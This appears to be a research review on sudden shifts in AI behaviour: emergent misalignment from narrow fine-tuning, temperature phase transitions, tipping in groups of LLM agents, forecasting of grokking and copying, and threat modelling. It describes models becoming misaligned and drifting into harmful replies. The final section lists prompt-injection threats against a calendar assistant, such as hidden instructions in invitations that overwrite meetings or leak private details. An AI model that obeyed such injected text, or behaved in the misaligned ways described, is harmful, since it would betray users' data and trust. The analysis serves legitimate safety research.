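Wang and colleagues explain the spread by personas. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. If flawed answers are typical of a malicious or sarcastic character, the model can easily fit the new data by strengthening that character, which then affects its answers on other subjects too. Experiments on a feature inside GPT-4o linked to dubious characters supported this. Increasing the feature made the original model misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

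Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that the training damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They asked four large models to answer a questionnaire on moral values while playing various characters. After fine-tuning on insecure code, a measure of how consistently the models played each character fell by 65% on average. It also fell after training on secure code, but by less.

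Li and colleagues argued in August 2026 that the spread can be predicted more simply, because misbehaviour is worst on questions that the original model represents much like the training examples. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each model's internal activity on 822 questions and measured how far it was from the average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, a judge rated how harmful the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

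The figure somewhat overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of answers. It is based on averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the scatter, and it comes from the layer that gave the best result, though many other layers showed the same pattern. For three of the four datasets, the nearer questions were also more open-ended and so left more room for a harmful answer. Adding random words or characters to the end of a question often changed the harmfulness of the answers considerably, but distance did not predict these changes, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12.

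Their objection to a universal "misalignment direction" is more convincing. They computed a direction for each fine-tuned model by taking the average difference in internal activity between its misaligned and aligned answers. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction lowered the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

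In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked in October for shared components instead of shared directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. On 168 questions outside those subjects, the three models' misalignment rates were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%, respectively.

To find the components responsible, they took the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model and inserted it into the original. They then ranked 368 heads by how far this moved the original's internal activity towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top five for all three models. Finally, they restored the original outputs of each model's top five heads while it answered nine test questions, 16 times each:

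| Training data | Misaligned answers, no heads restored | Top five heads restored | Five random heads from the same layers restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly contribute to the misbehaviour, and the answers did not become less coherent. Between 11% and 23% of answers were still misaligned, so other components must contribute too. The test used only nine questions and one fine-tuned model per subject.

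*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives related evidence that misalignment in different subjects depends on some of the same weights. Removing weights that matter for misalignment in one subject before any fine-tuning reduced the misalignment later caused by fine-tuning on another subject.

The shared heads are consistent with the unrelated directions that Li and colleagues found, because all three of Haseeb and Tahir's datasets consist of harmful advice, and advice datasets are the ones whose directions agree. Repeating the test with a model trained on insecure code would show whether the heads are shared across emergent misalignment in general or only across the kind that bad advice produces.

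## Shifts after training: sampling temperature, task size and interacting agents

The shifts described so far all came from changes to training. A finished model has fixed weights, but its behaviour can still change sharply when a user alters how it picks words, gives it a larger task or connects it to other agents. The developer may never learn about these changes or test their effects.

### How sampling temperature works

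To generate text, a language model computes a logit z_a for every token a in its vocabulary. A program then draws the next token at random, with probabilities

p_a = exp(z_a/T) / (sum of exp(z_b/T) over all tokens b)

This is the softmax with one extra number, the sampling temperature T. At T = 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. A lower T concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a higher T spreads it more evenly.

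Suppose one token makes sense and its logit is 15 higher than those of 50,000 unsuitable tokens. The program picks the sensible token 98% of the time at temperature T = 1, 84% at T = 1.2, 31% at T = 1.5 and 3% at T = 2. Each unsuitable token remains unlikely, but there are so many that together they become more likely than the sensible one.

This change is fast, but it is a crossover because it affects one token at a time and does not sharpen as the text gets longer. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) reports two rapid changes in a model's output, near T = 0.02 and T = 0.5, and suggests that the second is better described as a crossover. The second change also appears in a basic model that draws words by their overall frequency and ignores context. For a phase transition, tokens would have to influence each other across the whole text, and the system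 size would be the text's length.

### Does generated text have a critical temperature?

The best evidence for such a transition comes from Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024, revised June 2026). They used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to generate 10,000 texts for each combination of temperature and length, without discarding unlikely tokens. They replaced every word with its part of speech and measured how strongly a proper noun at one position predicts another proper noun later in the text.

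At T = 0.4, this correlation levels off above zero as the distance between positions grows, because the texts get stuck in loops. One text repeated "The number of schools in the United States" over and over. At T = 1.6, the text is gibberish and the correlation falls quickly with distance. At T = 1, it falls slowly, as a power law, dropping by about 37% for each tenfold increase in distance. Human writing also shows power-law correlations.

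To test whether the change sharpens with length, they calculated

τ = N × (variance of m between texts)

where N is the length of the text and m is the share of proper nouns in it. If distant words are unrelated, longer texts average out their differences. The variance then shrinks as 1/N, and τ stays constant. If every text is stuck in its own loop, the shares differ however long the texts are, and τ grows in proportion to N. Below T ≈ 1, τ grew in proportion to N, and above it τ levelled off. The contrast between the two sides therefore increases with length, as it should at a phase transition.

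The result held for Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and for models trained on five other languages. It also held when the researchers recorded only which characters were spaces, so it does not depend on the software that labelled the parts of speech. There was no transition at the start of training. At low temperature, τ did not begin to grow with length until step 128 of 143,000.

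Nakaishi and colleagues go further and argue that natural language itself is at a critical point. As evidence, they report that the trained model predicts real text best near T = 1. But training minimises the prediction error at exactly T = 1, so we would expect this result whether or not language is critical.

The power law is also weak evidence, as Kühn and Rosenow (2026) showed in October in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*. In their artificial language, one symbol produces two symbols, each of those produces two more, and after ten levels the result is a text of 1,024 tokens. Because they wrote the rules themselves, they could calculate the exact probability of each next token and apply a sampling temperature to it without training a network. Correlations followed a power law at every temperature they tried, and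 the exponent changed smoothly.

An approximate argument explains why. Two tokens are related through their nearest common ancestor. Suppose each link in the tree preserves 90% of a correlation. Doubling the distance between two tokens adds about two links, one on each side of the ancestor, so the correlation falls to 81% of its previous value. A correlation that falls by a fixed factor with each doubling of distance follows a power law, and changing the temperature only changes the factor.

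This does not explain why τ grows in proportion to N. That growth requires correlations that level off instead of fading, and the tree language showed none at any temperature. Kühn and Rosenow accept that real language models may have a transition that their grammar lacks. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) reports a transition in simulations of a richer kind of random grammar, compared across system sizes.

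The evidence from newer models is less clear. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling*, studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 texts per temperature. They measured a susceptibility that has the same form as τ but replaces parts of speech with the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. It peaked near T = 1.4 at every model size. A measure of how many independent ways the texts varied was lowest in the same region.

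At a critical point, the peak in susceptibility should keep growing as texts get longer. Ruan and colleagues instead report that the curve settled as the length increased from 100 to 300 tokens. They take this as a sign of reliability, though it fits a crossover better than a critical point. However, the divergence they fitted is so weak that growth would be hard to see, since moving ten times closer to the critical temperature raises the susceptibility by only 26%. They say that the pattern resembles a continuous transition, but that the analogy needs more work because a model that writes one token after another is not in equilibrium.

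The reported temperatures of 1 and 1.4 come from different models, prompts and measurements, so they do not necessarily conflict. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) reports that Qwen models of different sizes all switched from producing meaningful text to producing nonsense at the same temperature.

Many programs discard unlikely tokens before drawing one, and a temperature that is safe with one discarding rule can ruin the output with another. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) compares such rules on six models. At T = 1.5, performance collapsed on every task if the program kept all tokens or a fixed number of the most likely ones. Performance stayed flat or nearly flat under two rules that adapt the cut-off to each set of probabilities. At T = 2, one of these two rules still gave the best long texts, but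 26% of them fell into loops.

Some modern models rarely produce loops even at low temperatures. Nakaishi and colleagues suggest that loops would eventually appear, but only in texts much longer than people normally request.

### When a task outgrows the agent's record of it

An agent working through a long task has to keep track of what has already changed. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested how this tracking breaks down in three simulated environments, where agents moved objects between rooms and containers, found their way past locked doors, or ran software tools that depended on each other's outputs. The control parameters were the number of things to keep track of (the state size) and the number of conditions linking them. The order parameter was the share of runs that succeeded.

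At each step, one call to a language model chose an action and a second updated a written record of the environment. A third call checked the action but could not change it. The simulator stored the true state, so the researchers could compare it with the record at every step.

On the main grid, with 100 runs per setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded at moving objects when the state size was 5 and never when it was 20 or more. A finer scan with the fewest linking conditions put the threshold at about 14. The same procedure gave about 10 for Llama 3 70B, 16 for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-4o mini. Song and Cai conclude that stronger models fail at larger state sizes, but GPT-4o mini had a higher threshold than GPT-4o, the larger model. All four models are much weaker than the best of 2026, so their thresholds are weak evidence about current limits.

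The record usually failed before the actions did. Song and Cai counted the record as failed once its agreement with the true state, averaged over a few steps, fell below half, and the actions as failed at the first one the rules did not allow. Among failed runs near the threshold that showed both failures, the record failed first in 71 to 78%, depending on the model and environment. Both failed at the same step in 22 to 26%, and the action failed first in at most 3%. The median gap was two steps. In the object task with Claude Haiku 4.5, average agreement was 84% three steps before the first invalid action, 51% one step before it and 39% at the step where it occurred.

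This order suggests that the agents chose reasonable actions for a situation that no longer existed. A stronger test of cause and effect would be to correct the record in the middle of a run and see whether the actions recover.

Song and Cai call the result a "finite-grid phase transition", meaning that success falls steeply between neighbouring points on their grid. They make no claim about very large systems. This caution is justified because neighbouring state sizes on the main grid differ by a factor of two. Their choice of task also favours steep declines. They chose the object task for their main tests because, in pilot runs, it was the only one where success fell steadily for both models and by at least 20 percentage points between some neighbouring settings.

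They argue that success would decline gradually if small errors merely accumulated. But accumulated errors can also cause a steep drop when every step must succeed, just as all-or-nothing scoring can make perfect 50-token answers seem to appear suddenly. Plotting the record's accuracy per step against state size would help separate a true capacity limit from accumulated errors.

### Two agents that gain by matching

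Interaction can create a threshold even if every agent follows a smooth rule. Suppose that two agents repeatedly choose between actions A and B, and each earns one point when their choices match. If the other agent chooses A with probability x, then A earns x points on average and B earns 1 − x, so A leads by 2x − 1. Each agent turns this lead into a probability with the softmax, where β measures how strongly it responds to the lead. If both agents behave alike, they are in a steady state when

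x = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2x − 1)))

An even split, x = 0.5, always satisfies this equation but is not always stable. Near x = 0.5, each round of adjustment multiplies any deviation by β/2. With β = 1.9, a deviation shrinks by 5% per round and the agents return to the even split. With β = 2.5, it grows by 25% per round, so even a tiny imbalance drives the agents towards one action.

The critical value is therefore β = 2. Only the even split is stable below it, while above it the agents come to favor one of the two actions, and which one is random. They choose that action 69% of the time at β = 2.1, about 85% at β = 2.5 and 93% at β = 3. The share moves away from 50% without a jump, so the transition is continuous. The quantity m = 2x − 1 satisfies m = tanh(βm/2), the standard equation for a simple magnet.

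A small bias towards one action can make the agents' choices shift abruptly. Suppose that action A earns an extra 0.02 points whatever the other agent does, but the agents have settled on B. At β = 3, they choose B 92% of the time. If β gradually falls, so that they respond less to payoffs and explore more, B's share declines to about 65% at β ≈ 2.21. At that point the state in which most choices are B ceases to exist, and B's share drops to 21%. When β is raised back to 3, the agents do not return to B but choose A 94% of the time.

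The bonus turns a continuous transition into a jump with hysteresis. Only agents on the disfavoured action jump. If they had started on A, the same changes in β would have moved them smoothly down and back up.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) analysed a common learning rule whose steady states satisfy an equation of this form, with 1/β as the exploration rate. One example is the game Stag Hunt, in which two hunters earn 3 points each if both hunt stag and 1.5 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter earns nothing and the other earns 2. Against a partner who chooses at random, stag earns 1.5 on average and hare 1.75, so hare is the safer choice.

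In a simulation, both agents started close to hunting stag. They explored more for a while, then stopped, and ended up permanently hunting hare for half the payoff. In games like this, enough exploration by just one agent can cause the switch.

Temporary exploration can also help. In a simulated game with ten actions per agent, it led the agents to the best outcome from all 100 starting points. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that the possible gain and the possible loss are both unlimited across games. If the two players prefer different outcomes, the result can depend on when and how much each explores.

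Other equation models have more complicated boundaries. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) models agents choosing between two options that can become congested. Their behaviour depends on how fast they learn and how fast they update their beliefs about risk. Small changes in these rates can create several stable outcomes or lead to chaos.

### Committed minorities

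Agents who never change their choice have much the same effect as a bonus. Suppose that a share p of a large population always chooses A, while everyone else follows the rule above and has settled on B. If x is now the probability that one of the others chooses A, its lead is

(1 − p)(2x − 1) + p

At β = 2.5, the B state disappears once p exceeds about 4.4%. The threshold rises to about 9% at β = 3 and to 16% at β = 4, so agents that respond more strongly to payoffs are harder to tip. If the committed agents leave after the switch, the rest stay on A. *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) finds a similar irreversible switch in an equation model of public opinion.

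*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested committed minorities among language-model agents. In most of the simulations, 24 copies of one model were paired at random, and each named a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 otherwise. The groups came to agree on a single letter, even though each agent saw only its own last five rounds and its instructions did not mention a larger group.

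When the only choices were Q and M, agents with no memory showed no significant preference. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents and all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. The bias appeared only in how agents reacted to mixed experiences. After two failed rounds in a particular order, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 85% of the time. When Q and M were swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing only the first choice of single agents would have missed this bias.

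The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one letter and made some agents always name the other. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that changed the convention:

| Model | Agents in the group | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
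| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A group tips more easily towards the letter its members favour, as in the equation with a bonus. The Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, so agreement on Q was not a stable state for them. Ashery and colleagues cite comparable experiments with people in which a committed minority of about 25% was enough to tip the group.

The exact thresholds are uncertain because they rest on ten runs per experiment, and on only three for Llama 3, whose agents also had a shorter memory. For the other models, a change counted only if it happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. The researchers did not repeat this test with groups of different sizes, so it is unclear whether the transition sharpens as groups grow. All the agents used a sampling temperature of 0.5. Raising it might make groups easier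 to tip, as a lower β does in the equation.

A follow-up from October, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), uses a stricter method. It runs 200 simulations for each minority size and defines the critical share as the smallest that changes the convention in at least half of them.

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cautions that language models are still unreliable substitutes for people in social simulations. This limitation matters less for studying how groups of AI agents behave, although naming letters is far simpler than the work such agents do in practice.

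### Evidence from deployed systems

Much less evidence comes from deployed systems than from equations and simulations. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list phase transitions among the ways groups of adapting agents can become unstable, along with feedback loops, cycles and chaos. They define these transitions as bifurcations, points where a small change creates or destroys a stable state, as happens at β ≈ 2.21 in the example with a bonus. The small change could be the arrival of new agents. They note that most research has used simple learning algorithms in small, abstract games, and that they know of no case of chaos in frontier AI systems.

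Their main example from deployed systems is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-frequency trading algorithms helped push trading volume to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. Later studies concluded that the algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary market imbalances, but did not cause it.

Hammond and colleagues treat the crash as a feedback loop, in which each agent's actions change the conditions the others respond to. They add that agents with similar strategies may all buy or sell at once, and that this danger could grow if a few AI models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. The crash does not reveal a critical value, because nobody varied a setting and compared the results.

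## Whether sudden shifts can be forecast

Developers can rarely train a network at every nearby setting, so a warning of a sudden shift would be valuable. Researchers look for warnings in two main ways. One is to track a precursor, an internal change that comes before one particular shift in behaviour. The other is to watch for signs that many systems show near a transition: slower recovery from disturbances, larger random fluctuations and more disagreement between runs with different seeds.

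### General warning signs

The general signs come from the shape of the energy curve. In Landau's curve a·m² + b·m⁴, the valley at m = 0 flattens as a falls towards zero, so the pull back to the bottom weakens. Near the bottom, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies any disturbance by 1 − 2ηa. If each step also adds random noise of variance σ², the variance of m settles at about

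σ² / (1 − (1 − 2ηa)²)

With η = 0.1, this gives:

| a | Steps to lose half of a disturbance | Variance of m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.8σ² |
| 0.1 | 34 | 25σ² |
| 0.01 | 346 | 250σ² |

At a continuous transition, a reaches zero where the behaviour starts to change, so the warning gets stronger until then. Runs with different seeds also drift further apart because they receive different noise. The method's main attraction is that an observer can see these signs without knowing what m measures.

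A first-order transition can happen while the warning signs are still weak. In the curve a·m² − m⁴ + m⁶, the outer valley becomes the deeper one at a = 1/4. At that value, a system resting at m = 0 still loses half of any disturbance within 14 steps, and its variance is only about 10σ². The other valley can't be detected from the shape of the curve near m = 0. If noise carries the system over the ridge soon after a passes 1/4, the jump comes almost without warning. The signs become strong only if the system stays in the metastable state until a is close to 0, where the valley at m = 0 disappears.

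The delivery robot with two policies is an extreme case. Policy A scores the same on speed and safety at every weight up to 7/11, so the robot's behaviour does not change until the best policy switches.

These warning signs can also appear when no transition is coming. Fluctuations grow at a crossover too, as they did in the experiments on linear attention, and a higher learning rate or a smaller batch adds noise by itself. During training, the weights are still moving, so there may be no resting state from which to measure recovery.

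There is little evidence that general warning signs can predict sudden shifts in neural networks. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, cites a study by Hennick and Corlouer that found such signs in four kinds of transition but reported no lead times or false-alarm rates. Howe tested a general measure, which required no knowledge of the task, on grokking. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in fresh runs it raised alarms for networks that never generalised. It had mostly detected changes that Howe had made to the training method.

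### Forecasting when a model learns to copy

Forecasts based on precursors have done better. Induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, need another head that attends to the preceding token. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes these preceding-token heads forming first during training. Howe used this order to make forecasts.

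The main experiment used 30 small two-layer transformers, differing only in random seed, trained on an artificial language in which some passages repeat. Howe counted the copying ability as present once a model predicted repeated text better by 2 nats, which means giving the right token about seven times as much probability. The alarm went off when a measure of any first-layer head's attention to the preceding token passed 0.10.

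The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Models that triggered the alarm earlier nearly always learned earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 between the two times. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before learning, about 15% of training, and the lead ranged from 825 to 1,125 steps.

Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, which contained the correct time for all 15 other runs. Without the precursor, the interval would have to be 1,750 steps wide to cover all 30 runs.

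Training loss predicted the order equally well, with a correlation of 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps. By the time the loss had fallen enough to trigger an alarm, the model was already learning to copy. A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee a useful warning. The slight improvement in copying before the jump did not help predict its timing (correlation −0.03).

Howe then fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new models. The interval contained the correct time in all 10 runs with a wider network and fewer repeated passages, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

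The rule failed when training ran at a different pace. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. Howe looked back over 80 runs and found that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way through the time before the ability appeared. So the revised forecast multiplies the time of the alarm by 1.19, with a range from 1.11 to 1.36. This range covered all five runs at a learning rate Howe had not used before.

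For an alarm at step 5,500, that range runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480, which is 1,375 steps wide. The revised rule works under more conditions, but its range is much less precise than the original interval.

### Testing for false alarms

Measuring false alarms requires runs in which the ability never appears. Howe made some by removing all repeated passages from the training text, so that copying was never useful. For the others, Howe used a single-layer model, which cannot form an induction head. The alarm did not go off in any of these 15 runs.

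The first language made this test too easy. The current token was enough to predict the next one, so without repeated passages a model had no reason to attend to the token before it. Howe designed a second language in which the next token also depended on the token before the current one. Models now needed to attend to that earlier token, the precursor to copying, whether or not they could learn to copy. The simple alarm went off in all ten runs in which the model could not learn to copy.

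The corrected rule requires two signs at the same check: the precursor and a slight improvement in copying. It raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs in the second language or in the ten runs without repeated passages in the first language. In the ten runs that learned to copy in the second language, it correctly predicted the order in which they learned, a median of 1,900 steps in advance. Neither sign was reliable alone. The slight improvement in copying also caused brief false alarms in two of those ten runs.

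Across all the experiments, Howe reports that suitable rules raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. That is a good result, but a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in that many runs.

A forecast designed to avoid false alarms can fail when the training method changes. In experiments on grokking with handwritten digits, Howe combined several measurements into one forecast. For new seeds with the usual settings, it gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, 60% of the delay before generalisation, with no false alarms in networks that had learned the wrong structure. The warning time fell sharply when Howe changed the training method to control the size of the weights, because the forecast had used that size to rule out false alarms. A simpler measure of what the network had learned still gave a warning, but it was more prone to false alarms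 in networks that would never generalise.

### Predicting grokking

Grokking is a natural test for forecasts because the network's test accuracy stays low for so long. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to predict whether a network would generalise, but not when. They took the training loss over the first 400 steps, removed its slow trend and measured the size of the remaining oscillations. In one run, the network generalised at about step 7,000, so the first 400 steps were about 6% of the wait.

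In one study, a map of the early oscillations across different learning rates and weight decays resembled a map of test accuracy after 10,000 steps. This could let developers stop runs that will never generalise. But the resemblance does not give a false-alarm rate, and large learning rates increased the oscillations without necessarily leading to grokking.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, use a measure of how widely a network's internal activity is spread. They record the activity of its last hidden layer on 512 training examples. If a share p_k of the variance lies along direction k, the entropy is

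H = −(sum of p_k·ln p_k) / ln d

where d is the number of directions, here 128. H is 1 if the variance is equal in all directions and 0 if it lies along only one. In their networks H fell from about 0.78 to about 0.61 before generalisation, which corresponds to going from an equal spread over 44 directions to an equal spread over 19.

In all ten runs of modular addition, H dropped rapidly before the network generalised, on average by 1,020 steps out of about 14,400. On a harder task, combining permutations of five objects, the detector found the drop before generalisation in only five of ten runs. H also fell in simpler networks without attention that never generalised, so a fall in H can be a false alarm.

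They also fitted a formula in which the time remaining before generalisation is proportional to (H − 0.609)^1.65. Its average error was 3.2% one step before generalisation, when a forecast is no longer useful. Over the whole period beforehand, the median error was 21%, and they put the uncertainty for a single run at about 6,000 steps either way.

The threshold of 0.609 is the average value of H when the networks generalised. Individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so at least one network generalised before H had fallen to the threshold. This contradicts the paper's claim that H crossed it before generalisation in every run.

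The paper links the formula to the slower recovery expected near a transition, but the formula implies that H speeds up. H closes the last half of the gap to 0.609 in only 32% of the remaining time.

For predicting the length of the delay, the best evidence comes from *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, in which Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) revise the formula based on the shrinking of weights:

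delay ≈ 1 / (2κηλ) × ln(V_mem / V*)

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and V_mem is the sum of squared weights at memorisation. V* is the sum at which networks generalise, and κ corrects for the effect of the training method, AdamW. κ and V* were measured at one combination of settings and then used at others. V_mem is available as soon as the network has memorised its training data, so the forecast can be made at the start of the delay between memorisation and generalisation.

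In 26 runs with other settings, whose delays differed by up to a factor of 41, the formula's mean error was 17.7%. Runs with identical settings vary by about 20%, so a formula that ignores the seed could hardly do better. Across 46 runs that included other tasks and another type of network, the error was 23.3%.

The constants do not carry over to every network. κ was about 0.24 for one-layer transformers but 0.37 and 0.18 for two kinds of two-layer transformer. All else being equal, using the one-layer value would make the forecast about 50% too long for the first kind and about 25% too short for the second. The formula also assumes that the network will eventually generalise. When the researchers stopped the weights from shrinking after memorisation, none of the six networks generalised.

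### A formula for when a reply turns harmful

In October 2026, several news outlets, including Live Science (*Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*), reported a formula by physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo that predicts when a chatbot's answers will turn harmful. According to Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026), the formula was right in 18 of 19 cases across seven models from three developers. The research appeared in the journal *Patterns*, and two preprints from earlier in 2026 explain the method.

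The February preprint, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), sets out how the formula works. The user chooses six phrases that represent desirable answers and six that represent undesirable ones. The average internal activity for each group gives two lists of numbers, B for desirable and D for undesirable. A third list, A, represents the prompt. The dot product of two lists, such as A·B, measures how strongly they overlap. The number of desirable statements before the reply turns undesirable is then

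n = (A·B − A·D)·e^(A·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B)·e^(B·B/T)]

rounded up, where T is a constant that depends on the model's attention layers.

If the prompt overlaps more with D than with B, the reply is undesirable from the start. Otherwise it starts out desirable, and each desirable statement joins the text the model attends to. If B overlaps more with D than with itself, which is possible when the numbers in D are larger, these statements gradually pull the reply towards D. If B overlaps more with itself than with D, the reply stays desirable.

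If A·B = 0.32, A·D = 0.21, B·B = 0.64, B·D = 0.66 and T = 1, the formula predicts a switch after four desirable statements. If a slightly different prompt raises A·D to 0.30, the formula predicts a switch after only one.

The figure of 18 out of 19 matches the preprint from May, Johnson and Huo (2026), *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*. They tested two GPT-2, three Pythia and two of Meta's OPT models, with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. These are older models that continue text, not modern chatbots. The three prompts were "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?"

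The formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases, or in 18 of 19 when two borderline cases are excluded. This score does not measure whether it got the number of statements right. The forecast was also made after the model had produced one token, so an "immediate" switch may already have begun.

Most of the switches were immediate, so always predicting an immediate switch also does well. In the February tests, which used six models, that guess was right in 13 of 18 cases and the formula was right in 16. Three more correct predictions are weak evidence for the formula, especially since the cases reuse the same three prompts.

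Europa Press reports that the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm led to acceptable answers in one order and undesirable ones in another. This fits the formula, because each answer becomes part of the conversation and influences the next.

The evidence from real chatbots is less direct. Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot messages from conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. Harmful content was more likely when a larger share of the earlier conversation had been harmful, while the length of the conversation made no clear difference. Their theory predicts this pattern, but a user who keeps returning to a harmful subject could produce much the same one. The analysis used labels on the messages rather than the models' internal activity, so it did not test the formula itself.

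### Named abilities and unknown behaviour

All the successful forecasts concern behaviour that researchers had already identified. Howe knew that the models might learn to copy, which internal change would come first and how to test for copying. The grokking formula predicts success on a known test. Johnson and Huo's formula needs examples of the undesirable answers. None of these methods could reveal a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for.

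General warning signs could in principle help predict unknown behaviour, but they would show only that something was about to change. A developer would still have to test the model widely to find out what. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process before the GPT-4o update, so a general warning would not have identified the problem.

Kendiukhov hopes that developers can watch for precursors of unsafe behaviour during training and intervene before it forms. The internal feature that OpenAI researchers linked to dubious characters is a promising candidate precursor in a large model. Its activity rose even when the share of flawed examples was too small to affect the misalignment score. But the researchers identified the feature after they knew about emergent misalignment. They would need to test it on models that never become misaligned to learn how often it raises false alarms.

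The evidence on timing comes almost entirely from small networks. Howe also examined saved checkpoints of public language models with up to about a billion parameters, from the Pythia family and two generations of the OLMo family. The precursor came before copying in all three groups. In the newer OLMo models, the precursor was present after 1 billion tokens of training, when the model could not yet copy, and copying had appeared by the next checkpoint, at 21 billion. This confirms the order but gives little information about the lead time.

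Developers of the largest models usually train only one at full size, so they cannot calibrate a forecast on dozens of runs with different seeds. Most of the abilities that worry them have no known precursor, and they have no comparable models in which those abilities were blocked. Howe suggests building a collection of such models by removing the training data that an ability depends on. Blocking copying only required leaving out repeated passages, but it is much less clear what a developer would have to remove to block an ability such as deception.

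## Whether threat modelling can anticipate sudden shifts

Forecasts work only for behaviour that somebody has already thought of, so forecasters first need a list of what might go wrong with a system. Security engineers make such lists by threat modelling, a structured process that also includes deciding what to do about each problem. But there is a simple argument that threat modelling cannot anticipate sudden shifts.

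### How engineers model threats

The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, a statement of principles by 15 practitioners, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight security and privacy concerns. Engineers ask what they are building, what can go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they did the job well enough.

To answer the first question, engineers usually draw a diagram. Boxes represent people, programs and data stores, and arrows represent data flowing between them. Lines across the arrows mark trust boundaries, where data pass between parts with different levels of trust, such as the open internet and a company's server. The engineers then examine each arrow and boundary for ways an adversary could attack.

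A common checklist for this step is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created in 1999, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat, and security companies such as Sophos now also apply the checklist to AI systems.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe an assistant simple enough to serve as an example. It resolves clashes in a user's calendar with a language model that can call three tools: one lists events, one changes an event and one sends email. Suppose that outsiders can add invitations to the calendar. Two trust boundaries then matter most. Text that outsiders wrote enters the model's input, and emails leave for people who should not see the whole calendar. STRIDE might produce this list:

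| Kind of threat | Example for the calendar assistant |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | An outsider sends an invitation in the manager's name, and the assistant clears the afternoon for it |
| Tampering (changing data without permission) | A hidden instruction in an invitation makes the assistant overwrite meetings |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | No log shows whether the user or the assistant moved a meeting |
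| Information disclosure | The assistant emails private details to colleagues |
| Denial of service | Thousands of clashing invitations keep the assistant busy |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining extra powers) | An invitation lets an outsider send email from the user's account |

Hidden instructions of this kind are called prompt injection. They work because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) calls the problem currently unsolvable.

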